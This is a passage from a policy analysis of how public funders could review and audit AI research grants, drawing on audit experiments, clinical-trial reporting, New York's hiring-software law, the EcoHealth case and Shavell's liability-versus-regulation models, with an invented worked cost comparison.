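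The most practical objection concerns epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) otherwise praises the proposal but raises the question of how it would have worked in the first days of the outbreak, when scientists everywhere needed data on a new virus. The 2026 American policy on risky biology allows 30 days for urgent reviews, which would be far too slow. A funder could waive its restrictions in an emergency, but the data it released would stay public afterward.

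## Do researchers comply with reviews and audits?

Dataset download limits, promises to ethics panels and signed attestations work only if the people who agree to them keep their word. Two field experiments, on village roads in Indonesia and factories in India, suggest that audits improve conduct when people expect them and the auditors do not depend on those they audit. American authorities have often relied on people to come forward, as with clinical trials, hiring software and a grant for research on bat viruses, but many people did not, and the authorities were slow to act. None of this evidence comes from AI grants, so a funder has to judge how much of it applies.

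### An experiment on village roads

In 2003 Indonesia was paying thousands of villages to build small public works, most often to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A village typically received about $8,800, and government auditors visited about 4% of projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to build such roads. After the villages had won the money but before they started work, Olken told 283 of them that they would certainly be audited. Olken chose whole subdistricts at random, because officials who saw auditors in the next village might expect a visit themselves.

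Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each to estimate how much material the builders had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported spending. Some sand blows off the trucks, so the team built four short roads of its own to measure normal losses.

In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit, a fall of about 30%. If audits had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 17 experiments. When Olken included culverts and retaining walls, the evidence was stronger, with chance alone producing such a gap in about one in 29.

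Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the prospect of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly poor paperwork, such as a badly kept expense ledger, which was not enough to convict anyone of theft. The main penalty was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check.

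The programme already paid villages in instalments of 40%, 40% and 20%, and an open village meeting had to approve the builders' accounts before each of the last two. Only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of them from the village elite. Olken sent out hundreds of invitations in some villages, which raised attendance by about 40% but did not measurably reduce the missing money overall. Approval before payment can therefore miss a great deal when the approvers rely on the spenders' own accounts, though nobody knows how much money would have gone missing without the meetings.

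### Auditors who answer to the people they audit

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay their own auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licences for filing false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

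Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
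- They sent an independent team to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look normal. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

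The factories then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these factories risked the most from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together and could not tell how much each contributed, although they had some evidence that the accuracy pay helped.

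### What carries over to research grants

Olken's result suggests that a funder should tell researchers about an audit when it makes the award, while they can still change their plans. Giving notice costs almost nothing. The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed one, so it gives little evidence about the rates in between, such as the 25% ceiling in the American biology policy. If the effect had grown in proportion to the chance of an audit, a 25% chance would have cut missing spending by only about two percentage points. People may react more strongly than that to a moderate risk. A funder could find out by giving different groups of projects different audit rates.

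Roads and smoke are also easier to measure than most of the harm AI research can do, and audits can enforce only the promises that someone can check. An auditor could test the forum posts and model much as engineers measured gravel, but no measurement would show whether the team had thought hard enough about insurers.

The jobs for relatives suggest that problems can shift to whatever auditors don't check. If the forum team knew that auditors would test only for dialect bias, it might work on that and neglect the usernames. To reduce this risk, a funder could publish the list of possible tests and draw from it at random for each project.

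The motives also differ. The villagers in Olken's study could keep the money they saved on gravel, while academics who break a promise about safety are more likely to have run out of time. Audits might work better on academics because they have less to gain by cheating, or less well because a student who has left the project can't relabel the data, and the experiments can't show which.

The Gujarat findings apply more directly. If a funder required the forum team to commission its own audit, the team would have an incentive to choose a lenient firm. The funder could instead assign auditors from a shared pool, pay them itself and repeat some of their tests. At the Gujarat rate of 20%, 40 audits a year would mean eight repeats.

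### Clinical trials: registration and results

Compliance with US clinical trial law shows how researchers respond to a rule that applies only after the work is done. Since 2007, the law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, generally within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had posted results for 41% on time and 64% in total.

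The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for sponsors who ignore a warning, but the government had fined nobody when DeVito and colleagues did their count. Companies complied much more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors with many trials, who probably had staff for the paperwork, also complied more often than those with few. Many late results may therefore be due to a lack of time and help rather than a wish to hide something.

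The law also requires public funders to withhold the rest of a grant, and any future grant, from a grant-holder who has not posted results that are due. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials that NIH had funded or run. Sponsors had not posted results for 25 of them and had posted results late for another 12. NIH had taken little action and had continued to fund new work by researchers who had not reported their results.

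Leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would refuse papers on trials that researchers had not registered before starting them. The American registry grew by 73% in the five months around the deadline, from about 13,000 trials to nearly 23,000. There was no comparison group, but no other change seems likely to explain so sharp a rise. The journals could enforce their rule by looking up a registration number, and authors knew they would.

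These two rules differ in effort as well as timing, since registering a trial takes about an hour and preparing results takes weeks. Still, the journals enforced their rule by refusing to publish unregistered trials, while NIH kept paying researchers who had not reported results. An AI funder would repeat NIH's mistake if it made the forum team promise a privacy test and then paid the last instalment without asking for the result.

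### New York's law on hiring software

New York City went further than the trial law by requiring an outside audit. Since July 2023, employers there who use software to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers' websites and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, and about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had an audit among them.

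Nobody can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other judgements. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to explain the decision.

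A public AI funder could require a statement from everyone it funds, including those who think a rule does not apply to them. Failing to submit one would then be a breach, and auditors could check a sample of the statements that claim a rule does not apply. The American biology policy requires such statements, whereas New York gave its inspectors nothing to check.

Employers also had reason not to publish bad results. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit might help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. In nearly all the audits the students found, less favoured groups were selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. A common rule of thumb treats lower rates as a sign of discrimination. Employers with worse figures may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. The forum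 team would face a similar choice if the funder punished a bad test result as severely as a hidden one.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law depended almost entirely on complaints. The state comptroller reviewed two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. This suggests that the agency was reading the documents without testing them.

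The agency answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency declined to look for violations beyond those that people complained about, or to find out why so few complained. Job applicants rarely know that a program has rejected them, so complaints will probably always miss most violations. People whose posts are in the forum dataset would be just as unlikely to know about a violation.

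New York has since given the agency more money, more staff and a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. This is a law firm's advice to potential clients, but it fits Olken's finding that people respond to the threat of an audit. The threat may also make them stop the activity. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided hiring software because of the law, even without enforcement. That helped applicants only if people screened them more fairly than the software would have.

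Three years after the comptroller recommended changes to how New York City uses AI, the city had made only some of them, according to McDonough (2026) in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*.

### A condition that nobody checked in time

A condition set in advance can fail even when reviewers ask the right question, as the case of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, shows. NIH paid EcoHealth to study bat coronaviruses, and part of the work was done at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether some experiments fell under the government's pause on funding research that could make certain viruses more dangerous. NIH decided that they did not, but required the researchers to stop and tell the agency at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

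The health department's inspector general published an audit of the arrangement in January 2023, covering three awards worth about $8 million. EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million of this to eight partners, including the Wuhan institute. One experiment had produced viral growth that met NIH's benchmark, but NIH learned this only from a progress report that arrived almost two years late. NIH had not followed up when the report was due in 2019. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become that virus.

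The auditors questioned $89,171 of EcoHealth's spending, about 1% of the awards, so an audit of the invoices alone would have suggested a fairly well-run grant. The more serious fault was in the monitoring, and a simple deadline reminder might have caught it. NSF holds up payments when a report is overdue, which would have forced EcoHealth to deal with its late report in 2019.

The government also had little power over the foreign partner. NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and never received them. EcoHealth, which was responsible for its partners, could not make the institute hand over the notebooks.

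University committees will make yearly checks under the 2026 biology policy. They are closer to the laboratory than NIH was, but they will still depend on what researchers tell them, as Stanford's panel does with its yearly updates. An AI project's funder can reduce this dependence by collecting evidence itself, at least while the work runs on a public machine.

### What a computing centre can see

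A supercomputer's scheduling software, which decides whose job runs next, needs the submitter's identity, the award to charge and the number of processors requested for each job. It also records when the job started and ended and whether it crashed. The operator therefore has a reliable record of who ran each job, how long it ran and how large it was, without asking the researchers.

Some centres also log which programs and software libraries people run. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which will help to run the permanent NAIRR centre, helped to develop XALT, a tool that does this. A centre could see from such a log that the forum team, which is supposed to be studying text, had been loading image-processing libraries. The log could miss some software, because users can pack it into a sealed bundle that the log may record as a single program.

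Purpose is much harder to observe. A model that scores posts for depression and one that scores them for political opinions could use the same libraries and number of processors, and almost the same code. The operator would have to read the training data or labels to tell them apart. Operators can do that if their terms allow it, but reading everybody's files would take many staff and expose confidential data, including the private posts the check is meant to protect.

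The best-documented case of misuse is bitcoin mining, which has nothing to do with any plausible research proposal, so nobody had to judge whether the work was harmful. In 2014 NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities, using about $150,000 worth of computing to make coins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher may have tried to hide the mining by connecting through a site in Europe. The universities found out, and the researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers. The government then suspended the researcher from federal awards.

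The spot checks that Heim and Anderljung proposed for NAIRR could catch such an obvious mismatch. They also wanted to let researchers spend their compute budgets on models that other organisations host. NAIRR might then see only a bill, while the host would hold the record of what the researchers asked the model. To audit such work, a funder would need the host to agree before the project began that it would share its logs.

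A computing centre can easily learn that a project has grown, changed hands or switched to different software, and use those changes to decide whom to question. If the forum team's jobs suddenly needed four times as many processors, an officer could email the team that week to ask why, instead of reading about it in the final report. The reason might be innocent. Once the team moves its model to a laptop, the centre can no longer see what it does with the model.

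### Which penalties researchers would believe

Funders can withhold a grant instalment, cut off access to computing, demand money back or ban recipients from future awards. The largest penalty isn't always the most believable threat, because a funder may be unwilling or unable to impose it. The table gives a judgement of how believable each threat would be.

| Penalty | University | Start-up | Foreign partner |
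|---|---|---|---|
| **Withheld instalment** | Strong until the last payment | Very strong if short of cash | Strong if payments go through the main grant-holder |
| **Loss of machine access** | Strong for large projects | Strong, unless investors will pay for a private machine | Strong, and needs no foreign court |
| **Repayment** | Strong, since it has assets and wants more grants | Weak once the money is gone | Weak |
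| **Ban on future awards** | Strong for one researcher, doubtful for the whole university | Weak if the founders can start another company | Weak if it has other funders |

Withholding an instalment is the easiest penalty to carry out, since the funder doesn't pay until the researchers meet the condition. But little money is left to withhold by the time the dataset is ready. The forum team's funder could hold back 20% of the grant, or $120,000, until an auditor had checked the files. The university would care about this, but a student who wanted to publish before leaving would care less.

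An operator can close an account in minutes without involving a court or a foreign government. If it stopped the forum team halfway, the team would have to pay $50,000 for the remaining 25,000 GPU-hours at a commercial price of $2 an hour. The threat of closure is much weaker for small projects, and it ends when the last job finishes.

A clause that lets a funder reclaim its grant suits universities, which will still exist in five years and want to stay on good terms with the funder. A start-up that has spent its grant on salaries may have nothing left to return, so the funder would do better to pay start-ups in smaller instalments than to rely on repayment.

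Funding bans are the most severe penalty, but a ban on a whole institution is harder to impose and less credible than a ban on one scientist. If a university lost its life-science funding over one researcher's violation, as the U.S. Government policy allows, it would have to stop the work of many people who did nothing wrong. Agencies that need those laboratories may therefore hesitate to impose such a ban. Even a small chance of losing the funding, however, gives a university reason to check its researchers' attestations.

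The penalties in the EcoHealth case came late. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, but the institute had received no NIH money since 2020. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth for five years, more than five years after the missing report was due. Being barred hurt EcoHealth, a domestic non-profit that relied largely on federal grants, far more than it hurt the Wuhan institute, which is run by the Chinese state.

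Because penalties are hard to enforce against foreign partners, the 2026 policy relies more on checks before payment. Agencies must review the names and affiliations of everyone with a key role, refuse work that involves listed countries or institutions, and confirm that any other foreign laboratory meets American standards of oversight. An AI funder could take the same approach to compute by letting a foreign partner run jobs on the public machine, through an account the funder can close, without giving the partner a copy of the data.

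## A worked comparison of reviewing first, auditing later and doing both

Economists have compared checks before and after the event since the 1980s, mostly for accidents, drugs and pollution. They call the first approach regulation, which sets a rule that people must meet before they act, and the second liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Prior review of an AI project is a form of regulation. A later audit backed by penalties works much like liability, except that an auditor can look for a fault before it harms anyone.

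### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1983) works out the mathematics in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*.

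Liability works better when the person taking a risk understands it better than an official would. For example, no authority could know how likely a particular tree is to fall on a neighbour's garage. Rules set in advance work better when the danger is obvious or when judging it takes expertise that the authority has. At the grant stage, the forum team knows its own plans best, but the funder may know more about what went wrong in similar projects. A computing centre knows how many hours a team has used but little about why. Once a dataset exists, anyone with a copy can test it, so the team loses most of its advantage in knowledge.

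*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. But a developer who knows a system well may still be too optimistic about it, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that charging developers for the harm they cause fails to deter those who expect to cause very little.

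The second condition, ability to pay, matters because nobody can lose more than they have. In Shavell's model, a party spends x on taking care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, society wants the party to minimise x + p(x) × h. A party with assets y, whom victims would sue with probability q, instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller).

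Suppose that publishing the forum posts would do $2 million of damage, and that the most the funder could withhold is $120,000. If the funder audits a quarter of its projects and auditors find 90% of the faults in those projects, the chance of catching a fault, q, is 22.5%. A team that cared only about money would take as much care as if the damage were $27,000. The gap between the damage and the expected penalty is largest for data, where one release can hurt thousands of people. A university has more to lose than this team, and an operator can threaten to cut off computing time, but only until the last job has run.

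People can also escape a penalty because nobody traces the harm to them. Shavell's examples are diseases that appear years later and losses spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Someone an insurer rejects because of the forum model would face both problems. The law gives limited help. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the EU formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made evidence easier to obtain. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and do not require proof of fault, but a victim must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) adds that researchers have rarely tested whether duties to monitor and report on AI systems take effect when a system does harm.

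The fourth condition is cost, which favours liability because a court has nothing to examine until harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers cut the risk of a fire that does $100,000 of harm from 4% to 1%, and checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500.

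- Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 each.
- Random inspections with a $100,000 penalty must reach 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, which costs $10 per restaurant.
- Checking only after a fire costs $5 per restaurant, because restaurants with sprinklers have a fire 1% of the time.

The threat of a check after a fire works because skipping the sprinklers raises a restaurant's chance of being checked to 4%. An AI funder could save money in the same way by auditing only projects that attract complaints, but a leaked identity is much harder to notice than a fire. Shavell accepts that regulation may still be better where people cannot pay for the harm they cause or victims cannot prove what caused it.

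By these conditions, liability suits ordinary accidents, while many health and environmental risks need rules in advance. Public AI projects carry both kinds of risk. A wasted grant is a limited loss that is easy to trace, but a privacy breach may be hard to trace and do harm with no clear limit.

### When the two work better together

In an example from Shavell's 1983 model, each firm could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The regulator cannot tell the firms apart, so it must set one rule for all. The best rule is for each firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for firms that could do less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. The table shows how the best rule changes when firms are also liable.

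| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Better if used alone | Best rule when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, the combination works better than either method alone. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can relax the rule for everyone else. In the third case, the threat of being sued is too weak to change what any firm does, so liability adds nothing. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that a funder with credible audits can use a lighter prior review.

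Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine them. A firm may be unsure how much care a court will later demand. The working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), shows that this uncertainty can lead a firm to take too much or too little care. A firm that is only slightly unsure takes too much, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. A firm that is very unsure takes too little, because extra care barely changes its chances and it may escape liability anyway.

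A minimum rule set in advance makes firms take more care. This helps if they would otherwise take too little, as they may when they are very unsure of the standard, expect a lenient one or find care expensive. It makes matters worse if they already take too much. Where combining the rule with the threat of a court case helps, the minimum should generally be lower than the level of care that would be best for society, because the threat makes firms take more care than the minimum requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, described the 1990 result as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

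The forum team could reasonably be unsure, since nobody has settled how hard it should be to trace a post to its writer. A grant condition could require the team to search for 1,000 of its posts and fix the problem if it identifies more than ten authors. The team would then know the minimum, and the prospect of an audit would give it a reason to do better. If auditors already applied a clear and strict test, a separate review on the same point might only add work.

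Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that authorities should be lenient whenever they require approval in advance. They also think the law should not impose liability on activities that greatly benefit others, because the threat of it might stop people from undertaking them. Much public research would qualify for this protection.

### Starting a project that will probably do harm

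A funder might reasonably start a project that it expects to do more harm than good, if it can learn from the project and stop it cheaply. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) prove that a regulator should block an activity in advance only when its expected effect is negative and undoing it later would cost more than some threshold.

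Suppose a four-year project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of net harm a year and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of net good a year.

1. Blocking it gives 0.
2. Letting it run for four years gives −2 a year on average, or −8.
3. Starting it and stopping after a year if it proves harmful gives −2 in the first year, plus a 40% chance of 30 more, minus a 60% chance of paying the cost of stopping.

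The third option is worth 10 minus 0.6 times the cost of stopping, so it beats blocking if stopping costs less than about 17. Closing an account on a public supercomputer would meet that test, but recalling a published dataset would not, because no one can get the copies back.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that the possibility of a later reversal may lead firms to behave better, drop good projects, or deliberately make reversal more expensive. Their example of the last is Facebook, which began to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform after buying it. Similarly, a research team worried about an audit could publish its model early, so that the auditor could no longer prevent its release.

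Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator worried about an AI system first restrict it to a small group of users, then approve or withdraw it according to the results. The forum team could lend its model to a few counselling centres before publishing it. If nobody can reverse a release, they would allow it when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. They judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so a regulator that is too fearful would hold back good systems.

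### The calculation

The theory papers give formulas and invented examples but no measured rates for AI projects, so the figures here are also invented. In this example, a public programme makes 1,000 compute allocations, 20 of them to harmful projects. Each harmful project would do 100 units of harm, or $100,000 if one unit stands for $1,000.

A review costs 1. Reviewers catch 50% of harmful projects and avert all the harm those projects would have done, but they also wrongly block 5% of harmless projects, at a cost of 10 each. An audit costs 2. Auditors find 90% of the harmful projects they examine, but by then can avert only 30% of the harm. The net benefit of a scheme is the harm it averts minus its costs, so a programme with no checks would have a net benefit of zero.

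Reviewing all 1,000 projects works out as follows.

1. Reviewers stop 10 of the 20 harmful projects, which averts 1,000 of harm.
2. The reviews cost 1,000.
3. Reviewers wrongly block 5% of the 980 harmless projects. That is 49 projects, at a cost of 490.
4. The net result is 1,000 − 1,000 − 490 = −490.

Auditing a random quarter of the projects costs 500. The sample would include five harmful projects on average, and auditors would find 4.5 of them and avert 30 of harm on each, or 135 in total, for a net result of −365. This loss is smaller than the loss from reviewing everything only because the programme does less checking. If it spent the same 1,000 on audits, it could examine half the projects and would lose 730. On these figures, checking nothing would be better than either scheme.

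Sorting the projects first changes the result. Suppose the largest 100 allocations include 16 of the 20 harmful projects.

| Scheme | Harm averted | Cost of checks | Cost of wrong refusals | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 490 | −490 |
| Audit a random 250 | 135 | 500 | 0 | −365 |
| Review the largest 100 | 800 | 100 | 42 | +658 |
| Audit the largest 100 | 432 | 200 | 0 | +232 |
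| Review the largest 100, then audit those that pass | 1,016 | 276 | 42 | +698 |

Reviewing the other 900 projects would lose 1,148, because reviewers would stop only two more harmful ones. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from choosing which projects to check. Adding audits after the reviews gains only about 40 more, because the reviewers have already stopped eight of the 16 harmful projects and the programme must audit about 88 projects to find most of the other eight.

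### The break-even point for audits

The result depends heavily on how much harm auditors can still avert. Call that share r. Auditing the largest 100 projects then nets

16 × 0.9 × 100 × r − 200 = 1,440r − 200.

When r is about 0.6, this equals the 658 from reviewing them. Audits alone therefore do better than reviews alone only if people can still avert more than about 60% of the harm when the auditors report. The share is well below 60% for published personal data and misuse by anonymous people, but it can be higher than 60% for wasted money if the audit comes early in the grant.

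Doing both beats either check alone when r is between about 24% and 95%. Below 24%, the audits prevent too little harm to justify their cost, and the programme should only review. Above 95%, auditors can repair almost everything, and the programme can skip the reviews.

A funder can also raise r by auditing earlier. If auditors examined the forum dataset after the team had used its compute but before it published anything, they might avert 90% of the harm. Auditing the largest 100 projects at that point would net 1,096. Subtracting 1 for each of the 84 harmless teams that had to wait would leave 1,012, compared with 658 from reviewing proposals. However, the funder would need a way to stop teams from publishing before the audit.

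### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table covers only the largest 100 allocations and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption changed | Review only | Audit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +658 | +232 | +698 |
| Auditors can avert 60% of the harm | +658 | +664 | +914 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of harmful projects | +1,138 | +232 | +1,058 |
| The prospect of an audit leads 30% of harmful teams to fix their projects | +658 | +582 | +867 |
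| 60% of the harmful teams that reviewers block go elsewhere | +178 | +232 | +218 |
| The largest 100 include only 2 harmful projects | −49 | −146 | −210 |

If reviewers catch more than about 60% of harmful projects, audits find too little to be worth their cost, and review alone is best. If reviewers catch less than about 23%, audits alone beat review alone, and below about 11% they also beat doing both. The best available measurement, GAO's test with a fake study, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, so it can't show which of these ranges reviewers fall in. At 9%, reviewing the largest 100 projects would barely cover its cost.

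A higher rate of wrong refusals matters less if the programme reviews few projects. Suppose reviewers blocked 25% of harmless projects, the same as the share of English committees that refused the transfusion trial. Reviewing the largest 100 projects would still produce a net benefit of 490, while reviewing all 1,000 would produce a net loss of 2,450.

In Olken's Indonesian experiment, the certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about 30%. If audits deterred the same share of harmful AI teams, auditing alone would do almost as well as reviewing alone. It would do better than reviewing alone if it deterred more than about 36% of harmful teams, but doing both would remain best until audits deterred about 77%.

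Deterrence matters most for random audits, because it affects projects that nobody examines. Auditing a random quarter of all 1,000 projects would break even if the chance of an audit led 20% of harmful teams to fix their work. If deterrence grew in proportion to the probability of an audit, Olken's figures would imply about 7%, and the scheme would still lose more than 200.

Random audits could also repay their cost by deterring researchers from hiding risks. Suppose the programme relied on researchers' own statements to pick the 100 riskiest projects, then audited a random 10% of the other 900. These 90 audits would cost 180 and avert only about 11 of harm. But getting a harmful team to tell the truth, so that it faced both the review and the audit, would be worth about 60 to the programme. The random audits would therefore repay their cost if they stopped three such teams from hiding their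 risks.

**Going elsewhere.** A blocked team may rent a private machine. If more than about 58% of the harmful teams that reviewers blocked did so, audits alone would be the best scheme. This is the only row in the table where that happens. The calculation favors audits because it ignores teams that might also go elsewhere to avoid an auditor.

Some harmful projects, such as a model that helps design a dangerous protein or one that picks out faces in a crowd, may need very little computing time. If harm were unrelated to project size, the largest 100 projects would include only two of the 20 harmful ones. Every scheme that sorted projects by size would then lose money, because reviewing 100 projects pays for itself only if at least three are harmful, and auditing them only if at least eight are.

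The programme could choose projects for review by subject instead. Suppose it asked all applicants whether their project involved pathogens, health records or identifying people, at a cost of 0.1 each. If the 100 projects it picked out included 12 of the harmful ones, reviewing them would net 456, or 356 after paying for the questions. The programme would then review the forum team because of its posts about depression, however much compute the team requested.

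Some small projects may also do much more damage than average. If two of the 20 harmful projects would each do 1,000 of harm instead of 100, reviewing all 1,000 allocations would produce a net gain of 410 compared with checking none, provided that reviewers were as likely to notice these two projects as the others. Auditing a random quarter would still produce a net loss of about 244.

**Audits after a complaint.** The programme could follow Shavell's sprinkler example and audit only when somebody reported harm. If it reviewed the largest 100 allocations, 12 harmful projects would remain among the 1,000. Suppose half of them led to a complaint, but by then auditors could avert only 10% of the harm. The six audits would add about 42 to the 658 from the reviews, slightly more than auditing all 88 projects that had passed review would add. Groundless complaints would reduce this gain, and 21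 of them would eliminate it.
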